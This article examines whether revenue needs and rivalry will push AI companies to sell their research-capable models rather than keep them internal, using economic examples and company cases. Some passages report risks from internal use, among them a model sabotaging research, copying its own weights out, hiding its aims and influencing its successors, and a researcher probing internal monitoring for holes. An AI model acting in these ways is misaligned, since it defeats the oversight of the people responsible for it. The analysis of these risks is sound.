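# Commercial pressure to release research-capable AI models as public products

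## What it means to keep a model internal, and why release matters

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large AI models and sell access to them, either through an app or by charging other businesses per request. Before a model goes on sale, the company's own staff usually work with it for weeks or months. This period matters because staff now use new models for AI research, among other work, so a model can help build the next one before any customer has seen it. Researchers, executives and policymakers disagree about how long a company can keep such a model to itself when it needs money and its rivals are close behind.

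### From training to sale

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network loosely inspired by the brain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes how developers arrive at these weights. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, they refine it with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with tests until the model behaves as they want. They then give more people access to it in stages.

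| Stage | What happens | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers set the weights and refine the model's behaviour | The teams that train it |
| Internal deployment | Staff give the model real work, such as writing code or running experiments | Employees |
| Testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Employees and a few invited outsiders |
| Restricted access | The company lets chosen organisations use the model | Those organisations, on the company's terms |
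| General release | The company sells the model or offers it free, through an app or a programming interface | Any ordinary customer |

In practice, companies do not always follow the order in the table, and can put a model to work before finishing its safety training or adding any filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic added a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will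 not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. The rule does not itself govern other internal work or sales.

Definitions of internal deployment also differ, which affects which systems count. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that are on sale but also do sensitive work inside the company: AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add an intermediate case, in which staff run a publicly released model with extra capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters than customers get.

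Internal deployment is any use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is also on sale. Internal-only use means that nobody outside the company has access. The boundary is a little blurred in practice because some of the definitions of an internal model collected in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allow access for a few outside experts. Internal-only use can be a phase that every model passes through, or it can last for a model's whole working life.

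Under restricted access, a company lets some people outside its staff use a model without opening it to the general public. It might admit customers gradually or vet each one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes one reason to do so: security firms could use a strong new model to find and patch software flaws before attackers get a model of similar strength.

Companies seldom hand over the weights of a leading model in a general release. Customers send requests to a model on machines the company controls, and the company can cut off their access. They also receive a finished system, which may include a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects requests on risky topics and blocks or redirects them. An employee and a customer can therefore be using quite different tools even when the weights are the same.

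### Why the company uses it first

A research-capable model can carry out substantial parts of AI research, or of other scientific work, with little human help. No sharp line separates it from an ordinary model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a spectrum, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). At one end are tasks that AI companies have given to models for years, such as speeding up the arithmetic on their chips or writing code to filter training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. The field calls the full form of this process recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic has already moved some way along the spectrum. Constantin notes that a few weeks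 before Amodei's essay, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

The same ability shows in other sciences. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years. The public could read the proof long before it could use the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites the proof as a sign of how strong the unreleased models have become.

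A company has reason to try a research-capable model internally first, to find out what it does. It also has two commercial reasons to keep the model internal. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a model that does part of their work eases the shortage. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, at which point income from selling access might look small compared with what the model could achieve in-house. Second, competitors can buy access to any model on general release, and Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give them the tools that speed up its own work.

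Stix and colleagues based these arguments largely on incentives when they made them in 2025. They said that public evidence was thin and offered a handful of cases, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before release. They established that companies have a motive to keep models back, but not how strong it is compared with the motive to sell, which is an empirical question.

### What release changes

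Research-capable models pose two kinds of danger, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, for instance by having it plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. Keeping a model internal is a fairly good defence against misuse by outsiders, because they have no access to it, but does nothing by itself to prevent misalignment.

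*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the evaluation group METR, argues that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves may steal the weights, or an employee may secretly misuse the model. The model itself, working as an agent inside the company, may sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or recruit human helpers by persuasion or coercion. Company safety policies at the time centred on testing models before public release, an approach that suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. Testing an AI model just before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use, and it does little to prevent theft.

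METR also pointed out that some of these steps are easier to undo than others. A company can end public misuse by withdrawing the model from sale and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and lasts as long as the company stores them. METR therefore asked companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure the weights before building anything stronger, and to tell the public more about models that are not on sale. It compared these models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must contain long before anyone thinks of a product.

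Almost two years later, METR's argument looks stronger. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At least one leading company accepts METR's central point. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The internal period is delicate because the model has wide permissions and few people observe it. According to Stix and colleagues, a model that helps with research needs to read the company's code, perhaps including its safety systems, and to write code, some of which will go into training the next model. It may also need to run that code, on large amounts of compute, faster than a human engineer can review it. Its safeguards may be weaker than those on the public product, since researchers often work with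 "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards tend to reduce capability somewhat, and a company gets no customer complaints when it leaves them out of an internal model. Stix and colleagues most fear that a model that hides its real aims will gain influence over the research that produces its successors, or that a company will gather great economic and political power before anyone outside notices.

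They called much of this speculative, and outsiders still get only glimpses. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. California, New York and the European Union now also expect developers to report on the risks of internal use.

After a model's general release, some users will try to talk it past its safeguards, far more persistently and in far more ways than any test team. Independent researchers can also probe it for signs of misalignment and publish what they find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes this benefit of release in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), and proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He adds that if a company's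 safeguards are too weak for public release, they are surely too weak for a model that is building the next generation.

That inference is only partly sound. A model might give a weapon recipe to a stranger who asks in a thousand different ways, and still do honest research for staff who never ask for one. Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger. A monitor that misses a user building a weapon can't be relied on to catch a group of AI agents quietly corrupting training data.

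Release gives outsiders access to the model, but the company continues to use it for research with the same permissions, and the risks that METR described continue. Release therefore raises the risk of misuse immediately, but lowers the risk from misalignment only if outsiders find faults and the company acts on them.

### Two claims about speed

People who say that strong models always reach the public soon may mean that each model goes on sale soon after the company builds it, or that the public soon has the strongest model in existence. The first can be true even if the second is false.

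Suppose a company starts using a new model internally every three months and puts each one on general release six months later. Its release lag, the time from a model's first internal deployment to its general release, is six months. Even though every model is released on schedule, the best one a customer can buy is always two generations behind the one staff are using.

The gap depends on both the release lag and the pace of progress. If some measure of ability doubles every *D* months and the release lag is *L* months, the staff's model is ahead of the public one by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a lag of three months and a doubling time of six, the factor is about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to three months, the factor rises to 2, even though the lag is unchanged. Patel makes the same point and expects the lag to lengthen too, because a release requires classifiers, user interfaces,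 legal work and secure arrangements with cloud partners, none of which helps the company's research.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell very capable models, but both also have far more powerful ones that they haven't released, according to people who spoke to Mills. Even Anthropic's continued release of new, very capable models is uncertain at present. Constantin reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. Commercial pressure might restore the earlier pace of releases and still leave Anthropic with a permanent head start over its customers.

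### The pressures to sell

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real". The pressure comes from the need for revenue, from rivals and from investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a model that only employees can use brings in no sales. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits may find a competitor already selling something as good. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait, rather than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry, as a sign of investors' influence. However, the newly listed company's shares rose by roughly 7% after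 it announced its delays, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

Some observers think these pressures will soon force companies to sell their research-capable models. Others expect that once a model speeds up research enough, its owner will gain more by keeping it. A third group holds that companies should keep some models internal whatever they lose by it, and evidence that companies will release them anyway doesn't refute that view. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that one can check: how long strong models have stayed internal so far, whether companies can afford to wait, how much a model is worth in research compared with on sale, whether a company can sell a model without its research ability, and whether any policy or law has delayed a release.

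## The view that commercial pressure will force release

On this view, the need for revenue and the threat from rivals will soon make a company sell its research-capable model, whatever its managers prefer.

### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, made the case for this view in his June 2026 essay "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do". Willison (2026) quotes the central passage. Ball was objecting to government limits on new models. The administration had withdrawn Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the public and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). But a company loses about as much money from a week off the market whether the government or the company itself orders the wait, so his reasoning also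 applies to a company that chooses to hold a model back.

Part of Ball's argument is that delaying a release loses companies money. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, cost an enormous amount to train, and companies earn back a significant part of that in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay cuts into the short period in which a company can recover its costs.

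The rest of the argument is about the size of the market. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. Ball writes that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve whichever 100 companies the government allows. That number of customers was close to the real one. Evans (2026), in *28 June 2026*, reported that Anthropic could offer its latest models only to a named list of around 100 American companies and government agencies.

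A company that planned its data centres for a worldwide market could not pay for them by selling only to a few rich customers under restricted access, even though this would let it start selling at once.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has made a national version of the argument. He warned that restricting access to America's most advanced models could undercut the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

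Ball has a stake in the matter, so his premises need checking against other people's work. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced that he was leaving his think tank to build a policy team at OpenAI. By November he was its Head of Strategic Futures, the title given in his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on OpenAI's website.

### Why waiting costs money

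The argument about time has four steps:

1. A lead is perishable. A model earns its best margins only while nobody else sells anything as good.
2. Training is a sunk cost. The company has already spent the money, and keeping the model off the market recovers none of it.
3. A month of waiting loses a month of sales for good, because by the time the model goes on sale its lead is a month shorter.
4. A rival that releases first takes the customers, including those who were using the company's older models.

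There is decent evidence that leads are short. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's flagship for about four months in 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch, and made a gross profit of about $2 billion during GPT-5's four months as flagship. They liken such models to infrastructure that depreciates very fast. The estimate is rough because it relies on press reports and counts revenue from everything OpenAI sold at the time.

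The GPT-5 case only partly supports Ball. If the model failed to earn back its costs even on general release, a delay would have increased the loss. But OpenAI carried on anyway. Sevilla and colleagues explain that investors in fast-growing companies accept losses now if they expect profits later, so failing to recover a model's costs doesn't by itself force a company to release its models.

Prices also fall quickly once several companies can supply the same ability. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 35% every two months. Some of the fall presumably comes from cheaper computing, so margins need not shrink as fast as prices.

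Training costs favour release in two ways. Once a company has paid to train a model, any sale that more than covers the cost of running it leaves the company better off, even if it never recovers the training cost. Sales also help pay for the next model. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes an illustration from Amodei in which a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and takes $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion that year on training its successor. The first model has paid for itself, but the company still loses money. If it had kept the first model internal, it would have needed another $200 million from investors and would have had no sales to show them.

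Little keeps customers from switching AI companies. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, whereas a business can change its AI model by altering a setting. They conclude that an AI company can't stop investing and live off its lead. The blogger thomaaaskirk reasons similarly in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that a company that can't offer the cheapest models has to keep offering the best ones.

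Microsoft is an example of a large buyer that can switch between AI suppliers. It built a new package for businesses around Anthropic's Claude Cowork, but *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing a system that can rotate among models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Thompson had earlier expected switching to be harder for customers, because a model works best with software designed around it, but is now less sure how much that matters.

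### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company finishes a model six months before any rival can match it. While the company leads, the model earns a margin (revenue minus the cost of running it) of $2 billion a month. If the company releases the model at once, it earns $12 billion during its lead. If it delays release by two months, rivals still catch up after six months, so it earns $8 billion over the remaining four months, which is $4 billion, or a third, less than if it had released at once.

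If a lead lasts *T* months and the company waits *d* of them before release, it loses a share *d*/*T* of what the lead would have earned. The same delay therefore loses a larger share when the lead is shorter. GPT-5 led for about three months before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it, and a two-month delay with a lead that long would lose two-thirds of the earnings.

This calculation overstates the loss because it leaves out what the company earns while it waits, presumably from an older model. If that model brings in $1.2 billion a month, the company gives up only the difference of $0.8 billion a month, or $1.6 billion over two months, which is about 13% of the $12 billion. If a rival launches something better during the wait, however, the older model loses customers and the delay costs more.

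The pressure to release therefore depends largely on how much customers want the newest model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations would gain little by replacing a six-month-old model with the latest one, because their constraint is the difficulty of reorganising their work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that Fable accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue in August, which fits their view, though the figure comes from posts on X.

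That figure may understate what Fable was worth to the company. Anthropic had planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable, which would have reduced Fable's share. A leading model can also attract customers who then do most of their work on cheaper models, and Sevilla and colleagues note that even an unprofitable model can bring in customers and investment by showing progress. Still, a short delay probably costs much less than the simplest version of the example implies, at least while rivals have nothing better to sell.

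### Selling a model does not stop the company from using it

A company can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, then run one copy for customers and another for its own researchers. So the model's value in research, however great, is not in itself a reason to refuse to sell access to it. Anyone who expects internal-only use to last has to explain what the company would lose by selling access. Serving customers might use up scarce compute, allow the model's abilities to leak to rivals and end the company's lead, or give strangers access to something dangerous.

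Compute is a constraint, since chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. But a company short of chips can raise prices or limit usage, and will normally try both before it turns away every customer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected very high demand and included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity.

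Leakage is harder to deal with because the customers may include rivals, who can use the model in their own AI research or copy its abilities by distillation (training another model on its outputs). *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, treats this boost to other companies' research as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release.

Leakage also weakens the worked example, which assumed that rivals would catch up in month six whatever the company did. If rivals could instead catch up only by copying the model after its release, and needed six months to do it, the lead would begin on the day of release. A two-month wait would then postpone the $12 billion without reducing it. The truth is probably between these two cases, since competitors make a lot of progress on their own.

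A company can also be justified in delaying the release of a dangerous model if it trusts its staff with the model but doesn't yet have safeguards to stop outsiders from misusing it. This reason lasts only until the safeguards are good enough, just as a chip shortage lasts only until more data centres open. Leakage, however, gives a company reason to keep a model internal for as long as it is ahead of its competitors.

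### The case from principle

AI companies also say that wide, early access is good in itself. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, describes two possible futures in *Our principles*, one where a handful of companies control superintelligence and one where people hold that power in a decentralised way. He much prefers the second, and says OpenAI wants truly general AI to reach as many people as it can. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said it was committed to making its technology "freely and safely accessible", and that it offers ChatGPT free so that everyone can share in the opportunities AI creates.

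OpenAI also argues that society needs practice adjusting to AI, so it releases AI in stages to let people get to know each level of ability before the next arrives. It calls this policy iterative deployment. Altman traces the policy to OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, though he now calls that worry misplaced.

Anthropic puts more weight on caution, but its stated aim is similar. In the Fable 5 announcement, it wrote of bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". It also said that, to release the model sooner, it had accepted overly broad safeguards that would sometimes block harmless requests.

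Some people whose main concern is safety also favour early release. *Beware delaying public deployment* is mostly about AI systems that might seize power, either for themselves or for a few people. Like METR, its author worries about harm from internal use, which delaying public release does nothing to prevent. Delay would also leave everyone else knowing less about what AI can do and with less time to respond. The essay therefore advises companies not to delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author considers restricted access a poor substitute, because full release shows far more people what a model can do. The essay is fairly tentative about all this, and grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

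The companies' statements are weaker evidence of what they will do, because acting on their principles has mostly been profitable so far. The statements also allow for delaying release. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to give up some of its users' empowerment for resilience. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic has paused its own general releases despite its stated aim.

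Even a strict commitment to iterative deployment, which rules out sudden jumps in what the public can use, would not limit how far public access may lag behind that of the company's own staff. A company that released every model in order, each two generations late, would arguably still meet the commitment.

### Why a company might still hold back its best model

The commercial argument explains why a company would want to sell something soon, but it is less convincing as a reason to sell its strongest model, because customers can only compare products on the market. If a company's internal model scored 100 on some test of ability and its rivals' best product scored 80, the company could win most customers with a product that scored 85 and keep the rest of its advantage for its own research. thomaaaskirk argues that companies must keep offering the best models, but predicts in a footnote that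 Anthropic will keep its own best one internal. These claims are consistent if the best model on sale is weaker than the best in existence.

A company can also sell access to its strongest model while withholding some of the model's capabilities. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Safeguard classifiers in Fable 5 flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, and routed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, so the company could earn money from nearly all of the model's ordinary uses. But a biologist who paid for Fable 5 got the older model's answers to most questions about biology.

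OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. At that level a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, sets out stronger safeguards for the release. Commercial pressure may have helped bring both models to market, but it didn't force either company to sell its model without restrictions.

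Ball's point about data centres has the same limitation. The companies need customers worldwide to pay for their machines, but those customers could be using an older model or a restricted version of the latest one. However, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an article about the attractions of hoarding models, accepts that keeping the latest ones from the public would probably destroy AI companies' revenue from selling API access.

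This argument assumes that rivals do not slow down. Thompson argues that a general slowdown would benefit the leading companies commercially, because models have improved so fast that other parts of the business have fallen behind. Leads would also last longer. If the lead in the worked example lasted twelve months instead of six, at the same monthly margin, a two-month wait would cost a sixth of the total margin instead of a third. A company that slowed down alone would not get these benefits, and if a rival then started selling its own best model, the company might have to release more than it had planned.

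## The view that the best models will be worth more kept in-house

A company can sell access to a model and still use it, so it has a financial reason to keep its best model in-house only if selling access would lose it more money than customers would pay. That could happen in trading or drug discovery, where customers with the same model might compete away profits the company could have made alone. Customers might also use the model to build software that competes with the company's own products, and other AI companies might buy access to help them catch up.

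### Uses that lose value when shared

In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Abramovitch (2026) argues that AI companies will have difficulty making money in the usual ways. They can't cut research much without falling behind, and they can't raise prices much while open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up within 6 to 12 months. He concludes that they will start their own businesses using models that nobody else has.

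Abramovitch's main example is quantitative trading, in which firms use statistics and software to decide what to buy and sell. Some of these firms already use language models to analyse earnings reports or judge the tone of news stories, and he expects trading arms inside AI companies to take over such strategies. By his figures, the industry makes about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, and the largest firms make as much as $50 billion each.

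In a reply to a commenter, he explained why an owner would not share such a model. Suppose that bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and that traders can move $100 million worth a year across the gap. The only trader who knows this makes $1 million a year. If a second trader finds out, competition narrows the gap to perhaps 0.5%, and the two make $500,000 a year between them, or $250,000 each if they split it equally.

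The first trader therefore can't sell the secret at a profit. Even if the second trader handed over everything it earned, the first would have $500,000 instead of $1 million. Abramovitch's general rule is that an edge's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it. If one firm alone would make *V*, then *n* firms together make *V*/*n*, and each gets *V*/*n*². With five firms, each gets 4% of *V*. He gives no evidence for this exact rate, but the argument holds as long as the total falls as more firms share the edge.

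Most uses of AI stay just as valuable when others have the same model. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so every new customer adds to what the AI company can earn. Shared access reduces a model's value somewhat in drug discovery, because two firms may race to patent the same molecule and only one can win. The effect is limited because there are many diseases and molecules to work on.

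Trading revenue is large enough to interest an AI company. A tenth of the industry's revenue would be $20 billion a year, about what OpenAI was making in total in early 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). However, some of that revenue presumably depends on capital, fast connections and relationships with exchanges, which a better model would not provide.

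A company could also keep its edge in trading while still selling models. Abramovitch accepts that AI companies may go on selling second-best models, or models that lack the abilities needed to trade on earnings reports. Anthropic did something similar with biology in Fable 5, though for safety reasons. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to withhold particular abilities than to keep the whole model off the market.

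There is little evidence that any AI company trades on its own account. Abramovitch mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no products, is doing so. *The Last Company*, a blog essay, repeats a rumour that the start-up is building a hedge fund. The essay also asserts that Anthropic has hired from the trading firms Jane Street and HRT and has already started a trading arm. Neither essay gives a source for these claims.

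Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, for $400 million according to the same blog essay, is firmer evidence that Anthropic is interested in a business beyond selling models. Abramovitch thinks Coefficient Bio could plausibly help Anthropic discover drugs. But Anthropic could equally use the firm to improve the tools it sells to drug companies, so the purchase doesn't show that Anthropic intends to keep a model for itself.

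### Why the owner might still prefer to sell

One commenter asked Abramovitch why the owners of shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Building a model and using it well in another industry take different skills, so its owner may earn more by renting it to people who already know that industry.

Abramovitch agreed that specialisation brings gains, but replied that most shops have low margins or small markets, so a landlord gives up little by leaving them to others. A trading edge is far more profitable, and selling it destroys much of its value.

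The argument for keeping the best models in-house works for trading, but not for most of the economy. An AI company that wanted to replace its customers would need to learn insurance, farming, construction and hundreds of other businesses, under managers who know little about any of them. In industries it hadn't entered, it could earn money only by selling access.

Anthropic has tried ordinary business on a small scale. It worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that builds organisations run by AI, to have Claude operate a vending machine, and Andon later gave Claude a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. *The Last Company* concedes that neither was a major commercial success, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited intelligence and predicts that a much stronger model would almost certainly make a profit. Even if it did, the shop would have to earn more than the company could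 get by selling access to other shopkeepers to justify keeping the model in-house.

A short lead also limits which industries are worth entering. The same commenter pointed out that within 12 months everybody may be able to do what a leading company can do now, and Abramovitch thought the gap was closer to six months. Six months is long enough to profit from trading, which brings in money daily, and may be long enough to find a promising drug, because a patent would outlast the lead. It is much too short to build a bank or a chain of hospitals.

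An AI company could avoid some of these problems by licensing its model to a single trading firm. Abramovitch mentions partnerships as a possible form of in-house profit-making. The trading firm would contribute capital and expertise, and the two would share an edge nobody else had. This would be restricted access, since an outside firm would use the model, but other customers would be no better off than if the model had stayed internal.

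### Selling products instead of models

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, writing in Big Technology, expects AI companies to make more money from finished products than from letting other businesses build on their models. He thinks the best strategy depends on how close the race is. One or two companies with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. If several companies are about even, competition pushes down the price of access, and they should sell products instead. A company with a narrow lead, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best by reserving its newest model for its own products, so that competitors have to build theirs with older technology.

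Kantrowitz thinks the race is becoming crowded. Chinese companies offer strong open-weight models, while Google, Meta and SpaceX can pursue AI without worrying much about immediate profit. He expects that five to seven companies may end up at the frontier.

AI companies have begun to compete with their customers. In February 2025, Anthropic launched a coding tool, Claude Code, that competed with Cursor, which ran largely on Anthropic's models. A year later, Brookings reported that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it. Anthropic then released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services in those fields, fell sharply.

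Anthropic has also refused to serve some competitors. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product without its approval. In April 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and its chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". It cut off OpenAI that August and xAI the following January. OpenAI and Google also forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones.

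These refusals show that a company can withhold a model from selected rivals while selling it to almost everyone else. Brookings doubts that the refusals currently do much damage, because a software developer who loses access to Claude can switch to an equally capable model from OpenAI or Google. Even if all the leading American companies refused, cheap Chinese models would still be available.

This is also a problem for Kantrowitz's strategy. A company with a narrow lead has a reason to keep its best model for its own products, but its competitors can build on something almost as good. The strategy works best when the lead is large enough for customers to notice but too small for the company to rely on selling access at a high price.

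In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2026) expects a more gradual change. He predicts that companies will release their best models later through programming interfaces, which let other businesses build the models into their own software. The delay would save scarce computing capacity for more profitable uses and make distillation harder. He thinks people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best model available, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools.

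Lambert expects these effects to become clear over 5 to 10 years. In the near term, he thinks the shortage of compute and heavy investor subsidies will affect prices and margins more. If one company delayed releasing its programming interface by a few months, that would therefore be weak evidence for his forecast, especially if it did so for safety reasons.

Neither forecast implies that the best models will stay internal. If a company sells a coding tool that runs on its strongest model, customers may be able to have that model write and run AI experiments. Closing the programming interface would make it harder for other businesses to build on the model or copy it, but it would keep the model's research ability in-house only if the company's products were too limited to be used for research.

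Kantrowitz himself recognises that his scenario may seem unlikely, and reports that Altman has disavowed it.

### Helping rivals' research

Selling rivals access to a research-capable model makes the owner's advantage less valuable because, as in trading, an advantage is worth most when nobody else has it.

Suppose a model lets its owner make *s* months of ordinary research progress every month, while rivals continue at the ordinary speed. If the owner keeps the model internal for *L* months, its lead grows by (*s* − 1) × *L* months of ordinary progress. If *s* is 1.5, waiting three months adds about six weeks to the lead. If *s* is 3, the same wait adds six months. The incentive to keep a model internal therefore grows as models get better at research.

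This calculation assumes that rivals have nothing similar. If a rival's own internal model already lets it work at 1.4 times the ordinary speed, buying access to one that raises this to 1.5 times would help it very little. Because the leading American companies have similar capabilities, they would probably gain less from each other's models than the calculation implies. A company a year behind would gain more, and the leader would have more reason to deny it access.

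Contracts offer only partial protection, because a rival can get access to a model without buying it directly. xAI got access to Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer, before Anthropic blocked xAI. In an interview that Brookings quotes, Amodei admitted that Anthropic is "not perfectly good" at stopping other companies from using its models internally.

Holding a model back protects a lead only if competitors wouldn't soon catch up anyway. Lambert expects rapid progress across the whole field, and thinks people exaggerate when they say recursive self-improvement will give the leading companies an unassailable advantage. If he is right, a company that held its model back would give up sales for an advantage that others would soon match. But if the model improved its successors quickly enough, even a short head start could be worth more than the lost sales. The dispute is largely about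 the size of *s*, and determining it requires measurements of research inside AI companies.

### A game in which nobody sells

Companies might also decline to sell their models because they expect competition to make selling unprofitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter gave a simple example in which several equally advanced projects all keep their models off the market.

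Each company would have to spend $10 million on things such as a misuse monitoring team, an interface and help manuals before it could start selling its model. A company that was the only seller would make $100 million. If several companies sold similar models, they would undercut each other until the price only just covered the cost of running the models, and each would lose its $10 million.

If the $100 million is what the lone seller makes before set-up costs, the results for two companies are as follows, in millions of dollars:

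| | B sells | B does not sell |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | A loses 10, B loses 10 | A gains 90, B gets 0 |
| **A does not sell** | A gets 0, B gains 90 | Both get 0 |

The commenter suggested that all the companies might realise that selling wasn't worthwhile. But if the game is played only once, that outcome is unstable, because A gains $90 million by selling if B stays out. Both companies selling is also unstable, because either would save $10 million by staying out. An outcome is an equilibrium if no company can do better by changing only its own decision. When each company makes a definite choice, the only equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one company sells.

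In another equilibrium, each company decides at random whether to sell. A company is indifferent between selling and waiting when it has a 10% chance of being the only seller, because a tenth of $100 million just covers the set-up cost. With two companies, each sells with a probability of 90%, so both stay out only 1% of the time. With five companies, each sells with a probability of about 44%, and all five stay out about 6% of the time.

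If not selling is to be the norm, companies need some way to deter the first seller. The commenter imagined that they might punish a company that started selling, even without an explicit agreement. They could do this by entering the market and driving down the price, but they would have to act quickly. If the $100 million came in evenly over a year, the first seller would recover its set-up cost in about five weeks, and a later response would not make selling a loss.

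The punishment is also expensive for the companies that carry it out. Each would spend $10 million to enter a market that its entry would make worthless, and would prefer another company to do it. The threat is believable only if companies expect to face the same choice again and think that a loss now will discourage others later.

Even then, the example assumes that the models are interchangeable, customers immediately switch to the cheapest, and companies have enough chips to serve everyone. When chips are scarce, a seller can't take all of its competitors' customers, so prices may stay well above running costs.

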